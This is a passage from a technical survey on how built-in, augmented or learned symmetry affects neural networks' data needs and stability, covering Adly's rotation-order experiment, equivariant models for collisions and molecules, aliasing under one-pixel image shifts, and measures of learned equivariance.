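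As with small deformations, the invariance cannot be exact within that range. Exact invariance to a turn of 60 degrees would imply invariance to three of them, which make a half-turn, so the output has to change gradually with the angle. Even limited invariance is a disadvantage if the label depends on fine differences in position, as it did in Misiakiewicz and Mei's target with alternating signs.

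## Whether neural networks show the saving in practice

The theorems that predict a saving of up to a factor of |G| apply to kernels, whose features stay fixed during training. Networks that learn their features might save less. They might also learn the symmetry from the data, leaving little to gain from building it in.

### A direct measurement

Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, measured the saving on a task with an adjustable symmetry group. Each input is a point in a ring-shaped region of the plane, and its label depends on whether cos(nθ) is positive, where θ is the point's angle. The two labels alternate around the ring in 2n equal sectors, so rotating by any multiple of 1/n of a full turn leaves the labels unchanged. The symmetry group consists of these n rotations. Adly tested seven values of n from 1 to 12 and added 5% label noise.

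Five models shared the same small network, with 1,185 parameters:

- The built-in model averages the network's output over the n rotated copies of each input, which makes it exactly invariant.
- The wrong-angle model also averages over n rotated copies, but the angle between them is 0.7 times the correct one.
- The augmented model trains on all n copies but sees only one copy at test time.
- The weight-decay model has a penalty on large weights that restricts the network about as much as averaging does.
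- The ordinary model has none of these additions.

For each model and order, Adly looked for the smallest training set with which at least three of five runs reached 80% accuracy. The sizes tested doubled at each step, from 50 to 6,400. A dash in the table means none of these sizes was large enough. The last column comes from a smaller replication with new random seeds.

| Order n | Built-in | Ordinary | Wrong-angle | Ordinary ÷ built-in | Same ratio, replication |
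|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 800 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 800 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 100 | 800 | 3,200 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 200 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 8 | 2 |
| 12 | 400 | 6,400 | – | 16 | 2 |

The task gets harder as the order n grows, because the sectors become narrower, so even the model with built-in invariance needs more examples at high orders. Adly therefore compares the two models at each order. If invariance divides the number of examples the ordinary network needs by n, the ratio between the two models' requirements is n, and a plot of the logarithm of this ratio against the logarithm of n should have a slope of 1. The measured slope was 1.28, so doubling the order increased the saving by a factor of about 2.4 instead of 2.

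Adly calls the study exploratory, and the figure of 1.28 is fragile. Adly chose the relative slope after seeing the data, and the training sizes are so coarse that every ratio has to be a power of two. Resampling the seven orders gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.92 to 2.05, but this treats each entry in the table as exact. In the replication, the slope was only 0.47 because the ratio fell to 2 at orders 8 and 12. Adly used the replication to calculate an interval that also allows for differences between runs, and this interval, −0.63 to 1.72, includes zero.

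A further test with finer steps between training sizes gave a slope of −0.82, with an interval of −4.82 to 1.71. The test is inconclusive because it covered only orders 4, 6 and 8, and the ordinary network never reached the target at order 8. It does not rule out that the coarse steps produced the agreement with theory.

In the replication, the slope also fell as the accuracy target rose, from 0.96 at 70% to 0.80 at 75%, 0.47 at 80% and 0.14 at 85%. Adly had expected it to stay level or rise. The kernel theory doesn't explain the decline either, because in that theory the saving approaches |G| as the number of examples grows. The experiment is good evidence that invariance can reduce a small network's data needs several-fold, but not that the saving equals |G|.

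The controls help show where the saving comes from. With weight decay, the relative slope was −0.04 and the network never reached the target at orders 8 and 12, so a general restriction on the network does not reproduce the benefit. The wrong-angle model needed 4 to 16 times as many examples as the ordinary one from order 3 to order 8, and it failed completely at order 12.

Adly considers this harm the study's most reliable finding and cites an interval of 0.79 to 3.26 for it. But that interval compares the wrong-angle model with the built-in one. Against the ordinary network, the wrong-angle slope was −0.77, with an interval of −1.93 to 1.48. The sample counts in the table are therefore better evidence of harm than the slopes.

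The wrong rotations do not form a group, because n steps of 0.7 times the correct angle add up to 252 degrees instead of a full turn. Averaging over them blurs the output around the ring instead of making it invariant, and this blur nearly cancels the pattern the network has to learn. At order 12, it shrinks cos(12θ) to about a tenth of its height.

Even the correct average saves data but not computation. The built-in model runs its network n times for each example, so if it needs n times fewer examples, total computation stays about the same.

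### Building the symmetry in or learning it

A network can also acquire an invariance during training, through data augmentation or a regularisation penalty on outputs that change under the transformation. To see how the approaches are related, suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and swapping the two inputs should not change the result. The training data are (1, 0) with label 1 and (0, 1) with label 3, and the labels differ only because of noise.

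- Building in the invariance forces the two weights to be equal, and their best common value is 2.
- Augmentation adds a swapped copy of each example, so both inputs now occur once with label 1 and once with label 3. The best weights are again 2 and 2.
- Regularisation keeps the original data and adds a penalty λ(w₁ − w₂)². With λ = 1 the best weights are 1.67 and 2.33, and both approach 2 as λ grows.

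For kernel ridge regression, Mei and colleagues showed that full augmentation gives the same predictor as an invariant kernel. In *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, Duan and Montúfar (2025) prove a related result for networks with several layers but no nonlinear operations. Their networks can have a narrow middle layer, which makes training a non-convex problem that could have local minima that aren't global.

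Duan and Montúfar study the critical points, where the gradient of the squared error is zero and training could stall. Full augmentation and built-in invariance have the same critical points. Only the global optimum is a minimum, and the rest are saddle points, from which the error can still fall in some direction. Regularisation adds saddle points but no extra minima, and its solution moves continuously towards the solution with built-in invariance as the penalty grows. These results describe which solutions training can reach, but not how many examples or steps it needs.

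*Symmetry-Aware Feature Learning* analyzes how many examples nonlinear networks need. The target applies one hidden pattern at r shifted positions of a d-dimensional input and adds up the results. The number of examples depends on an exponent p, which describes how weak the target's signal is at the start of training. For p of at least 3, and ignoring logarithmic factors, a network with shared weights needs on the order of d^(p−1) examples to find the pattern. A network without shared weights needs r·d^(p−1), but full augmentation reduces this to d^(p−1). With d = 1,000, r = 10 and p = 3, that is on the order of one million examples with weight sharing or full augmentation, and ten million with neither.

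Augmentation achieves this by averaging each training step over r copies, which makes the step less noisy. The average direction of the steps does not change, because the target and the distribution of inputs are already symmetric. With less noise, Waber and colleagues can use a learning rate r times as high. Training then makes the same progress with 1/r as many new examples, although each step requires r times as many evaluations. This r-fold saving in examples matches the advantage of exactly P that Mori and Weber found for weight sharing over P uncorrelated positions.

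The equivalence depends partly on the loss function. Waber and colleagues use the negative product of the label and the output. With this loss, averaging the loss over all copies gives the same result as averaging the outputs first, but with squared error the results differ. Their lower bounds apply only to one form of stochastic gradient descent with particular learning rates, so another method might find the pattern with fewer examples.

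Adly's augmented model shows how much such details can matter. In the main experiment it never reached 80% accuracy at order 3 or above, even at orders where the ordinary network succeeded with 50 or 200 examples. But when Adly averaged its predictions over all n rotated copies at test time, the model matched the built-in one exactly. In all 245 pairs of runs in the replication, the two had identical validation accuracy after every pass through the data.

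Adly's augmented model averages the outputs for the n copies before it calculates the loss. When it also averages at test time, it performs the same computation as the built-in model, so their results must match mathematically. Averaging before the loss probably also explains why the model failed on single copies. If the outputs for two copies are +5 and −3, their average is +1, so the pair counts as correct in training even though the second copy alone gets the wrong label. Common forms of augmentation calculate a separate loss for each copy and would penalise the −3. Adly's result therefore does not show that ordinary augmentation fails without averaging at test time.

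Augmentation also has a cost when the transformations are too strong. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, bound the gap between training and test error by three terms:

- the difference between the original data and the augmented data
- the amount of information that the trained model retains about its training examples
- the model's sensitivity to the choice of transformations.

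All three terms depend on the group diameter, the greatest distance that a transformation can move an input. A larger diameter does more to stop the model from memorising its examples, but it can raise the first and third terms. The bound therefore favours moderate augmentation, which is also common practical advice. But distance between inputs is an imperfect measure of an augmentation's strength, as the shifted handwritten 1 showed.

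An older way to value an augmentation is to count the real examples it replaces, as Geiping and colleagues did in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (2023). Duan and Montúfar describe the paper as suggesting that augmentations that promote invariance can be worth more than invariance alone, particularly on small and medium-sized datasets.

A single network trained on augmented data is usually only approximately invariant. Dong, Flinth and Gerken (*Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks*, 2026) note that the average over all random starting weights is exactly symmetric, but approximating it means training many networks. Huang, Flinth and Gerken (*Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, 2026) instead average the weights from different moments near the end of a single training run. Their theory for very wide networks predicts that this improves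 the symmetry by more than the general gain in accuracy would explain. They observed the improvement on five image datasets and a molecular-graph task.

Invariance learned from augmented data may also be less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Duan and Montúfar cite experiments by Moskalev and colleagues in which this invariance deteriorated quickly as the data moved away from the training distribution, while invariance learned through regularisation largely persisted.

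### Simulated collisions

If networks can learn a symmetry, building it in might matter only when data are scarce. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested this on a physics simulation in which 3 to 10 rigid objects fall and collide. The model receives the objects' positions at two moments and predicts their positions at a third. Shifting, rotating or mirroring the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, changes the correct answer in the same way, so the task is equivariant.

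They compared a standard transformer, the general-purpose design behind most large language models, with a transformer whose layers are equivariant to these transformations. The standard transformer also had some built-in structure, because both models ignored the order of the surface pieces that made up the objects and moved each object as a rigid body.

To measure data efficiency, Brehmer and colleagues fixed the training compute at 10^18 arithmetic operations and varied the number of distinct examples from about 370 to about 37 million. The equivariant transformer did better than the unaugmented standard one, and its advantage grew as the number of examples fell. With augmentation, the standard transformer matched the equivariant one on small datasets, where training went through the same examples thousands of times. On the largest dataset, where training used each example only once, augmentation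 made no difference and the equivariant model still did better.

They found no formula that described the effect of dataset size well, so the experiment gives no saving factor to compare with the theory. It does show that augmentation can replace built-in symmetry when data are the main limit and there is enough computation to train on the same data many times.

The results for compute were clearer. With practically unlimited data and budgets from 10^16 to 10^19 operations, the equivariant model's loss was about half that of the standard model at every budget. For a budget of C operations, the fitted curves are

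standard loss = 1.03 / C^0.268 and equivariant loss = 0.14 / C^0.236.

The exponents agree within their uncertainty, so the advantage is roughly a constant factor. These curves imply that the standard transformer would need about 12 times as much compute to match the equivariant one at 10^18 operations. However, two models with the same operation count could differ as much as tenfold in training time, and the equivariant model used the hardware less efficiently. Its slower training could therefore cancel most of the 12-fold advantage.

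The two models also differed in how best to use more compute. The fits imply that with ten times the compute, the equivariant model should have 4.8 times as many parameters and be trained on 2.1 times as much data, while the standard model should have about 2.0 times as many parameters and be trained on about 5.1 times as much data. Comparing the two models at one fixed size could therefore disadvantage either one.

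For continuous groups, the theory predicts a larger exponent in the rate at which error falls with more data, not just a constant-factor improvement. But shifts and rotations in three dimensions remove only six dimensions, while each scene contains thousands of surface pieces, so any change in the exponent would be too small to detect here. Brehmer and colleagues also point out that they tested only one task and two designs, using about a million times less compute than the largest language models at the time.

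### Molecules and proteins

Molecules are a natural test for built-in symmetry, because rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces on its atoms. A network that predicts these energies and forces is called an interatomic potential. *E(3)-equivariant graph neural networks for data-efficient and accurate interatomic potentials* (Batzner and colleagues, 2022) reported learning curves for such networks at several training-set sizes. Adly calls the data efficiency of the equivariant networks striking, but notes that the study did not vary the size of the group or test a wrong symmetry. The comparison therefore supports using equivariant designs but does not test the factor |G|.

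A model whose error falls faster with more data can still be less accurate on a small dataset, as *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) points out.

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) extended the comparison to 34 million training examples, each used once. They trained one network without built-in rotational symmetry and three that build it in differently. For all four, the error fell as a power of the training compute. The exponent was larger for the designs that represent direction in more detail, both when compute was measured in arithmetic operations and when it was measured in hours on identical hardware. On this task the advantage of the equivariant designs therefore grew with scale, whereas in the collision experiment it stayed roughly constant.

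Simpler substitutes for an equivariant design did not reproduce this benefit. Averaging the unconstrained network's predictions over rotated copies at test time reduced its error by a constant factor, and the gain soon levelled off as the number of copies grew. Penalising departures from symmetry during training did not reproduce the benefit either. When the unconstrained network was trained repeatedly on a smaller dataset, it needed augmentation to avoid overfitting and keep improving at the same rate.

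Symmetry alone cannot explain the larger exponents, though. The most detailed design improved faster when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh let it represent more complex directional patterns, even though this did not change the rotations it was equivariant to. The four designs also differ in other ways, such as how many atoms each computation combines. Some of the gain may come from describing geometry better, which invariance theorems do not measure. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also left out plain transformers, because training them at scale was unstable.

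Many developers of large molecular models have nevertheless moved away from built-in rotational symmetry. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, had it, but AlphaFold 3 does not, and its developers report finding no need for it. According to *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, other generative models have followed because augmentation gives similar performance with simpler designs that need less compute. *Fast Organic Crystal Structure Prediction with Unit Cell Flow Matching* (2026) describes one such model for crystals, with up to 350 million parameters. *ProteinAE* (2025) reports state-of-the-art reconstruction of protein structures with a non-equivariant model. These systems show that strong results are possible without the constraint. But they differ from earlier models in many ways, so they do not show whether an equivariant model with the same data and compute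 would have done better.

Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, measured how much of such models' error comes from imperfect symmetry. They rotated a molecule, ran the model and rotated the output back. A perfectly equivariant model would give the same result for every rotation. For other models, the variance of the results across rotations is the part of the squared error due to imperfect symmetry, as in Elesedy and Zaidi's formula. They reported this part as a share of the total loss.

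In Shen and colleagues' three molecular tasks, this share fell to 2% or less within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps. In the task of predicting forces on small molecules, it fell to about 0.1%, even with 500 training examples instead of 950,000. The symmetry was much easier to learn than the forces.

The share of the loss caused by imperfect symmetry varied more in a generative model of proteins, which turns random noise into a structure step by step. After a million training steps, the share was only 0.04% when the input was pure noise, but about 6% late in generation, when the input was close to a finished protein. The early drop took about the same number of training steps with the full set of 225,000 proteins as with a thousandth of it.

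Shen and colleagues weigh this small penalty against speed. Equivariant models for three-dimensional rotations can be 10 to 100 times slower, partly because their code is less optimised, and they can be harder to train. A non-equivariant model may therefore reach a lower loss in the same training time on the same hardware.

However, the 2% share measures only the error that averaging over rotations would remove from a trained model, so an equivariant model could be more than 2% better. A model with built-in symmetry may also learn more of the target from the same examples, as invariant kernels do in Mei and colleagues' analysis. This would explain why imperfect symmetry causes so little of the loss in Shen and colleagues' models, even though the equivariant transformer in the collision experiment had half the loss of the standard one. It also fits Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's finding that averaging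 at test time leaves the exponent unchanged.

The choice is easier when the symmetry is simple to build in. A network that predicts a property unaffected by rotation can use the distances between atoms, which are quick to compute and already invariant. A transformer can ignore the order of its inputs simply by leaving out the signal that marks their positions. Shen and colleagues note that built-in symmetry is standard or relatively uncontroversial in both cases. The disagreement is mainly about outputs that must rotate with the molecule, where exact symmetry requires more computation.

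## How stable trained networks are, and how they become so

Many convolutional networks change their prediction when a photograph moves by a single pixel, even though convolution is equivariant to shifts and the networks should therefore not have to learn shift invariance from data.

### One-pixel shifts

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured how often a one-pixel shift changes the label a network finds most likely. They cut a square out of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and moved the square diagonally by one pixel. In five common networks, the label changed for 5% to 14% of the photographs. When they instead shrank each photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the label changed for 11% to 29%. They applied a fixed shift and did not search for one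 that would change the label.

The cause is subsampling. To save computation, most networks repeatedly discard values, for example by keeping only every second one in each direction. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives a short example, a signal that wraps around at the ends:

0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1.

Max pooling over two neighbours replaces each value with the larger of itself and the next one, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. This step is still equivariant. Keeping every second value leaves 0, 1, 0, 1. But if the input is first shifted by one place, the same two steps give 1, 1, 1, 1. The outputs now sum to 4 instead of 2, so even sum pooling over the whole signal no longer gives invariance.

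This is called *aliasing*, and it happens because the signal varies too quickly for the remaining samples to represent it. Each halving of the resolution also doubles the shift needed for exact equivariance. After five halvings, only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels in each direction qualify, or one in 1,024 whole-pixel shifts.

The standard remedy, anti-aliasing, is to blur the signal before subsampling. Zhang blurs after taking the maximum and before subsampling. In the example, averaging each value with its neighbours (weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4) turns the pooled signal into 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, repeated. Subsampling then leaves either 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 or 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. These still differ, but both add up to 3. Azulay and Weiss prove more generally that if a layer's output contains no frequencies too high for the sampling grid, its sum over the grid does not depend on the shift.

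On ImageNet, Zhang compared the labels that a ResNet50 gave to two shifted versions of the same photograph. Blurring with three filters of increasing width raised the share of matching labels by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 percentage points. Doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6 points. Blurring also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, although it discards detail.

Blurring is only a partial remedy, because later nonlinear operations can create new high frequencies. In an example adapted from Azulay and Weiss, a signal contains a single 1, and the blur has weights 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. Depending on where the 1 is, subsampling leaves 0, 4, 4, 0 or 1, 6, 1, 0, which both sum to 8. If the next unit subtracts 5 from each value and sets negative results to zero, the first version becomes all zeros and the second becomes 0, 1, 0, 0. When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's blurred networks on small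 photographs with a black background, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of the predicted labels.

Azulay and Weiss found that training on randomly positioned crops teaches a network the missing shift invariance mainly for images that resemble the training set. They scored each test photograph by its similarity to its ten nearest training images. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the predicted label for the most typical photographs, but it did so nearly 30% of the time for the least typical. Photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame with it, so a network can fit the training images without becoming invariant for small, off-centre subjects.

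Two other solutions remove the problem for whole-pixel shifts. One is to leave out subsampling, which makes the network invariant by construction. Such a network needs too much computation for large images, but on the small images of CIFAR-10 Azulay and Weiss found it about as accurate as an ordinary one, at about 80%. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) instead lets the sampling grid move with the image by keeping whichever set of alternate values has the largest norm. In Zhang's example, that set is 1, 1, 1, 1 both before and after the shift. The guarantee holds for shifts that wrap around the edges of the image.

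### Shifts in more recent vision models

When a camera turns slightly, a strip of the scene leaves one side of the picture and a new strip enters on the other. Shifman and Weiss (2024) imitated this in *Lost in Translation* by moving a 224-pixel window within a 256-pixel photograph. They tested very large pretrained models and AFC, a convolutional network designed to avoid aliasing.

They checked the representation as well as the label, using the representation to find the most similar of 1,300 other images of the same class. This test is strict because many of those images are nearly equally similar. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 photographs for which a one-pixel shift changed the result. "Worst" means at least one of the allowed shifts changed it.

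| Model | Label, random shift | Label, worst shift | Most similar image, random shift | Most similar image, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 5.5 | 13.6 | 24.0 | 53.7 |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6 | 14.6 | 18.0 | 43.0 |
| DINOv2 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1 | 5.7 | 13.7 | 34.4 |
| AFC | 1.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 10.2 |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 4.9 |

Shifman and Weiss's headline figure, that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the representation of about 40% of images, comes from the last column. Under random shifts, the best large models change their label only about 2% of the time. Scale alone does not guarantee this stability, since OpenCLIP, trained on two billion captioned images, changed its label as often as ResNet50.

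The last row shows a remedy that leaves the network unchanged. A fixed formula scores every crop of the photograph, and the network receives only the crop with the highest score. A slightly shifted photograph usually contains the same best crop, so the network receives the same pixels. This method lowered DINOv2's accuracy from 84.1% to 82.4%.

Transformers subsample too, because they cut an image into patches and compute one vector per patch. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) measures the effect in a small vision transformer, using shifts that wrap around. The ordinary version's accuracy fell from 70.4% to 50.9% when an adversary chose the worst whole-pixel shift for each image. Moving the sampling grid with the image made the network exactly invariant to whole-pixel shifts, at 68.4% accuracy, but its worst-case accuracy was 62.9% under half-pixel shifts, which change the values between grid points.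 A version redesigned to avoid aliasing was 70.5% accurate and stayed above 69% in both tests. Transformers can therefore avoid the loss of stability without losing accuracy, at least for shifts that wrap around.

*Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) replaced the fully connected layers at the end of convolutional networks with an average over all positions. This lowered the average relative loss under shifts from 0.09 to 0.05. The paper attributes the remaining loss to subsampling in the pooling layers, which causes aliasing.

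### Random deformations, with and without pooling

Testing stability to deformations requires moving different pixels by different amounts, which a shift does not do. Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018), in *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*, used random smooth warps. They placed a 5 by 5 grid of control points on each ImageNet image and moved each point randomly by up to 10 pixels in each direction. They then interpolated smoothly between the control points to get the displacement of every other pixel. For the smaller CIFAR-10 images, they used a 3 by 3 grid and a maximum displacement of 2 pixels in each direction.

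Ruderman and colleagues compared the representations of the original and the warped image at every layer, using the cosine distance, which is zero when two vectors point in the same direction. Some layers place all images farther apart than other layers do, so the researchers divided this distance by the median distance between unrelated images. A value of 0 means that the warp did not change the direction of the representation, and a value of 1 means that the warped image is as far from the original as a typical unrelated image is.

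The networks were variants of VGG, a plain stack of convolutional layers. They differed only in whether they reduced resolution by taking maxima, averaging, discarding values, or applying a convolution with learned weights that moves two pixels at a time. Each experiment used five random initializations.

Before training, the networks with pooling were more stable to the warps, as the classical argument for pooling predicts. During training they became less stable, while the networks without pooling became more stable. By the end, both kinds had nearly the same pattern of sensitivity from layer to layer, on both datasets.

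Ruderman and colleagues conclude that pooling gives too much stability for these tasks and that training has to undo some of it. The increase in sensitivity is good evidence that training moves networks away from their initial level of stability. It does not by itself show that a network held at that level would classify worse, because they did not train one that way.

### Smooth filters

In a network without pooling layers, stability has to come from the filters. A filter whose neighbouring weights are similar acts like a blur followed by a coarser filter, so its output changes little when features move slightly. Ruderman and colleagues measured smoothness by adding up the absolute differences between neighbouring weights and dividing by the sum of the weights' absolute values. A 3 by 3 filter with nine equal weights scores 0, and one that alternates between +1 and −1 scores 24/9, or about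 2.7. Randomly initialised filters average about 1.87.

Blurring the random initial filters made the untrained networks more stable, which shows that smoothness can cause stability. In artificial tasks where each class consisted of warped copies of one handwritten digit, the stronger the warps within a class, the smoother the filters were after training. Training on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 also smoothed the filters in every network design.

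When trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels, networks that reduce resolution in different ways no longer converged to the same pattern of stability. A common pattern thus seems to require labels that follow some structure in the images.

But smoothness cannot be the whole explanation, because in the networks with pooling, training made the filters smoother and yet made the representation more sensitive to warps. Something else must have outweighed the effect of the smoothing, possibly the way a layer combines the outputs of different filters.

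### Spatial pooling and channel pooling

*How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training* (Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways a network can learn to ignore a deformation. *Spatial pooling* adds up values at neighbouring positions, which a smooth filter does even in a network without pooling layers. It mainly removes the effect of local shifts. *Channel pooling* adds up the outputs of different filters, called channels. If one filter responds to a vertical edge and another to the same edge tilted by 10 degrees, their sum changes little when the edge tilts. Channel pooling can therefore also reduce the effect of local rotation and stretching.

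To distinguish channel pooling from spatial pooling, they randomly reconnected the channels of successive layers in trained networks, without changing the weights inside any filter. This destroys channel pooling but leaves spatial pooling intact. They measured the relative sensitivity, R_f, which is the sensitivity to random smooth deformations divided by the sensitivity to random noise of the same size. In the original networks, R_f fell from layer to layer. After the reconnection it still fell, but less, so trained networks use both kinds of pooling.

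The filters support this reading. In VGG11, a version of VGG with eight convolutional layers, training on CIFAR-10 smoothed the filters in layers 2 to 6 but not in layers 1, 7 and 8. Reconnecting the channels also made the most difference in those three layers. Training on ImageNet smoothed the filters in every layer except the first.

### Why sensitivity to noise grows

Training makes networks less sensitive to deformations but more sensitive to random pixel noise. The increased sensitivity to noise is surprising because averaging usually suppresses noise. Tomasini and colleagues explain it with a simple task in which each image is blank except for two bright pixels, and the label depends on how far apart they are. Networks learn this task mainly by spatial pooling.

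Suppose noise adds +1 or −1 to every pixel of a blank area. Over 100 pixels, the positive and negative values largely cancel, and their sum is typically about 10 in size. But the units in these networks set negative values to zero. If this happens before pooling, each pixel contributes 0 or 1, so the noise can't cancel and the sum is about 50. Over 400 pixels, the sum is about 200, compared with about 20 when negative values are kept, so the noise accumulates as the pooled area grows.

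By contrast, a layer that adds up the values in separate blocks is less sensitive to small movements of a bright pixel when the blocks are wide. Its output changes only when the pixel crosses from one block into the next, and wide blocks have fewer borders between them.

Write D for the mean squared change that a deformation causes in a layer, G for the same quantity under noise, both divided by the mean squared distance between unrelated images, and A for the width of the input region over which the layer effectively pools. For one-dimensional images, Tomasini and colleagues derive

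G ∝ A, and D ∝ 1/A with subsampling or 1/A² without it.

Doubling the pooled width therefore doubles the sensitivity to noise and cuts the sensitivity to deformation to a half or a quarter. Simple networks trained on the task followed these predictions. The derivation assumes that all filters in a layer act like one filter with equal positive weights, which is close to true for this task but not for photographs. For networks trained on photographs, wider pooling is a plausible cause of the rise in noise sensitivity, but how much of the rise it explains is unknown.

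### Learned equivariance

A layer with low sensitivity may have discarded the position of a feature. High sensitivity is harder to interpret because it can come from instability or from equivariance, in which the layer's output changes predictably when its input moves. Several measures are meant to distinguish the two.

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured how fast a network's output changes when an infinitesimal transformation is applied to the input and the matching transformation is undone on the output. This rate, the Lie derivative, is zero for an exactly equivariant network. Across hundreds of pretrained image models, they found that larger and more accurate models tended to be more equivariant whatever their design, and that trained transformers could be more equivariant than convolutional networks. They traced many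 violations of equivariance to aliasing, including aliasing created by nonlinear operations.

To use the Lie derivative, one has to specify how the output should transform. Class scores should stay the same, but it is often unclear how hidden layers should transform. Two measures from 2026 avoid this requirement.

*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) scores each layer between 0 and 1 for equivariance and for invariance by comparing its outputs for an image and for a slightly rotated, shifted and rescaled copy. The equivariance score is high if weighted sums over positions in one output correlate strongly with matching weighted sums in the other, which means the spatial information survives even if it has moved. The invariance score is high only if the matching sums also use the same weights at the same positions.

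In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, equivariance fell with depth from about 0.95, while invariance rose from about 0.11 to 0.34. Both patterns settled within the first 10 of 200 passes through the data. Training on transformed copies of the images raised both scores in the deepest layer, equivariance from 0.45 to 0.62 and invariance from 0.28 to 0.41. So a layer can become more tolerant of a transformation without losing information about it.

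The table gives Lin and colleagues' scores for models pretrained on ImageNet.

| Model | Equivariance through the layers | Invariance |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 (convolutional) | falls from 0.94 to 0.51 | 0.14 at the output |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 0.44, rising to 0.59, then 0.47 | 0.03 to 0.06 throughout |
| Mixer-B/16 (fully connected layers applied to patches) | rises from 0.36 to about 0.60 | 0.03, rising to 0.12, then about 0.09 |

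The transformer's low scores are consistent with Gruver and colleagues' findings. Lin and colleagues scored the vectors for the image patches and left out the class token, a separate vector that gathers information from the whole image. A transformer can keep detailed position information in its patch vectors and still produce a stable label.

Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measure how much information a layer's output for an image shares with its output for the rotated image. If the layer is equivariant, each output determines the other, so they share all their information, whatever rule connects them. The researchers could calculate the shared information exactly for all 65,536 black-and-white images of 4 by 4 pixels, after simplifying the outputs. The Sobel-X edge filter scored 1, the maximum, for half-turns, which rotate its output and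 flip the output's sign. It scored 0.20 for quarter-turns, to which it is not equivariant.

This calculation is impossible for the continuous outputs of real networks, so Schlesinger and colleagues instead use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities among a set of images before and after the rotation. If rotating the images only rotates or reflects the layer's outputs as a whole, the similarities stay the same and the score is 1. Training on rotated copies raised the last layer's score in most tasks across image recognition, fluid flow and material stress. It did not raise the score for adding colour to grey images, perhaps because colour depends more on texture than on position.

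They also show how the other measures can fail. On clouds of points in the plane, a version of the Lie derivative gave an error of 1.00 for an exactly rotation-equivariant network and 0.25 for an untrained one. This happened because the exact network's features rotate in a way the measure does not account for, and the untrained network's output hardly changes with its input. SEIS does not detect equivariance when a rotation mixes channels as well as positions.

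CKA can also miss large changes in equivariance error. When Schlesinger and colleagues subsampled the output of a rotation-equivariant network without blurring it, the error rose by 62%, from 0.134 to 0.217. When they blurred it first, the error rose only to 0.153. The CKA score stayed at about 0.999 in every case, so CKA could easily miss the aliasing that causes one-pixel failures. A score of 1 is necessary for equivariance but not sufficient. A layer that copies its input also gets a perfect score without having learned anything.

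### Worst-case, typical and infinitesimal changes

Ruderman and colleagues and Tomasini and colleagues averaged over random deformations, so some small deformation of the same image could still have a drastic effect. Ruderman and colleagues cite worst-case studies by Fawzi and Frossard and by Kanbak and colleagues, who found that convolutional networks can be quite sensitive to particular geometric transformations, though training on transformed images helps. In *ADef*, Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018) searched for small deformations that cause errors, by applying a series of small warps that each push the network towards a wrong label. They found such deformations for networks trained on handwritten digits and on ImageNet.

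Typical and worst cases differ widely even when an image shifts by a single pixel. In Shifman and Weiss's test, a random shift changed DINOv2's label for 2.4% of photographs, and the worst shift changed it for 6.6%. General deformations can vary in far more ways than shifts, so the gap could be much larger for them. The stability theorems for scattering and convolutional kernel networks bound the worst case, so random tests cannot confirm those bounds.

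Infinitesimal measures are limited in a different way because they can mispredict how a network responds to larger changes. Szymkowiak, Pałubicki and Adamczewski (2026), in *Beyond Local Linearity*, moved images in random directions by increasing amounts. They compared the actual change in each image's representation with the change predicted from its rate of change at the original image. In every trained network except one that had memorised random labels, the actual change was close to the prediction for tiny steps, exceeded it for intermediate ones, and fell to a shrinking fraction of it for the largest. Untrained networks showed no comparable peak in the ratio of actual to predicted change, and neither did the random-label network, although it reached 89.5% accuracy on its training images.

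Training against adversarial noise lowered the locally predicted response about 2,000-fold and moved the peak to steps 10 to 30 times as large. A network can therefore look extremely stable under very small changes but respond much more strongly than predicted to larger ones. Szymkowiak and colleagues used random pixel changes, so the exact pattern may differ for deformations. Still, a Lie derivative near zero does not guarantee that a network is stable under a rotation of five degrees.

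### The same predictions from a different representation

The choice of layer also matters. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, proves that a network's predictions do not, in general, determine whether its representation is invariant. Suppose a final layer predicts labels from a representation that is invariant to shifts. If we append the object's horizontal position to the representation and give it zero weight in the final layer, the predictions stay the same on every input, but the representation now changes with each horizontal shift.

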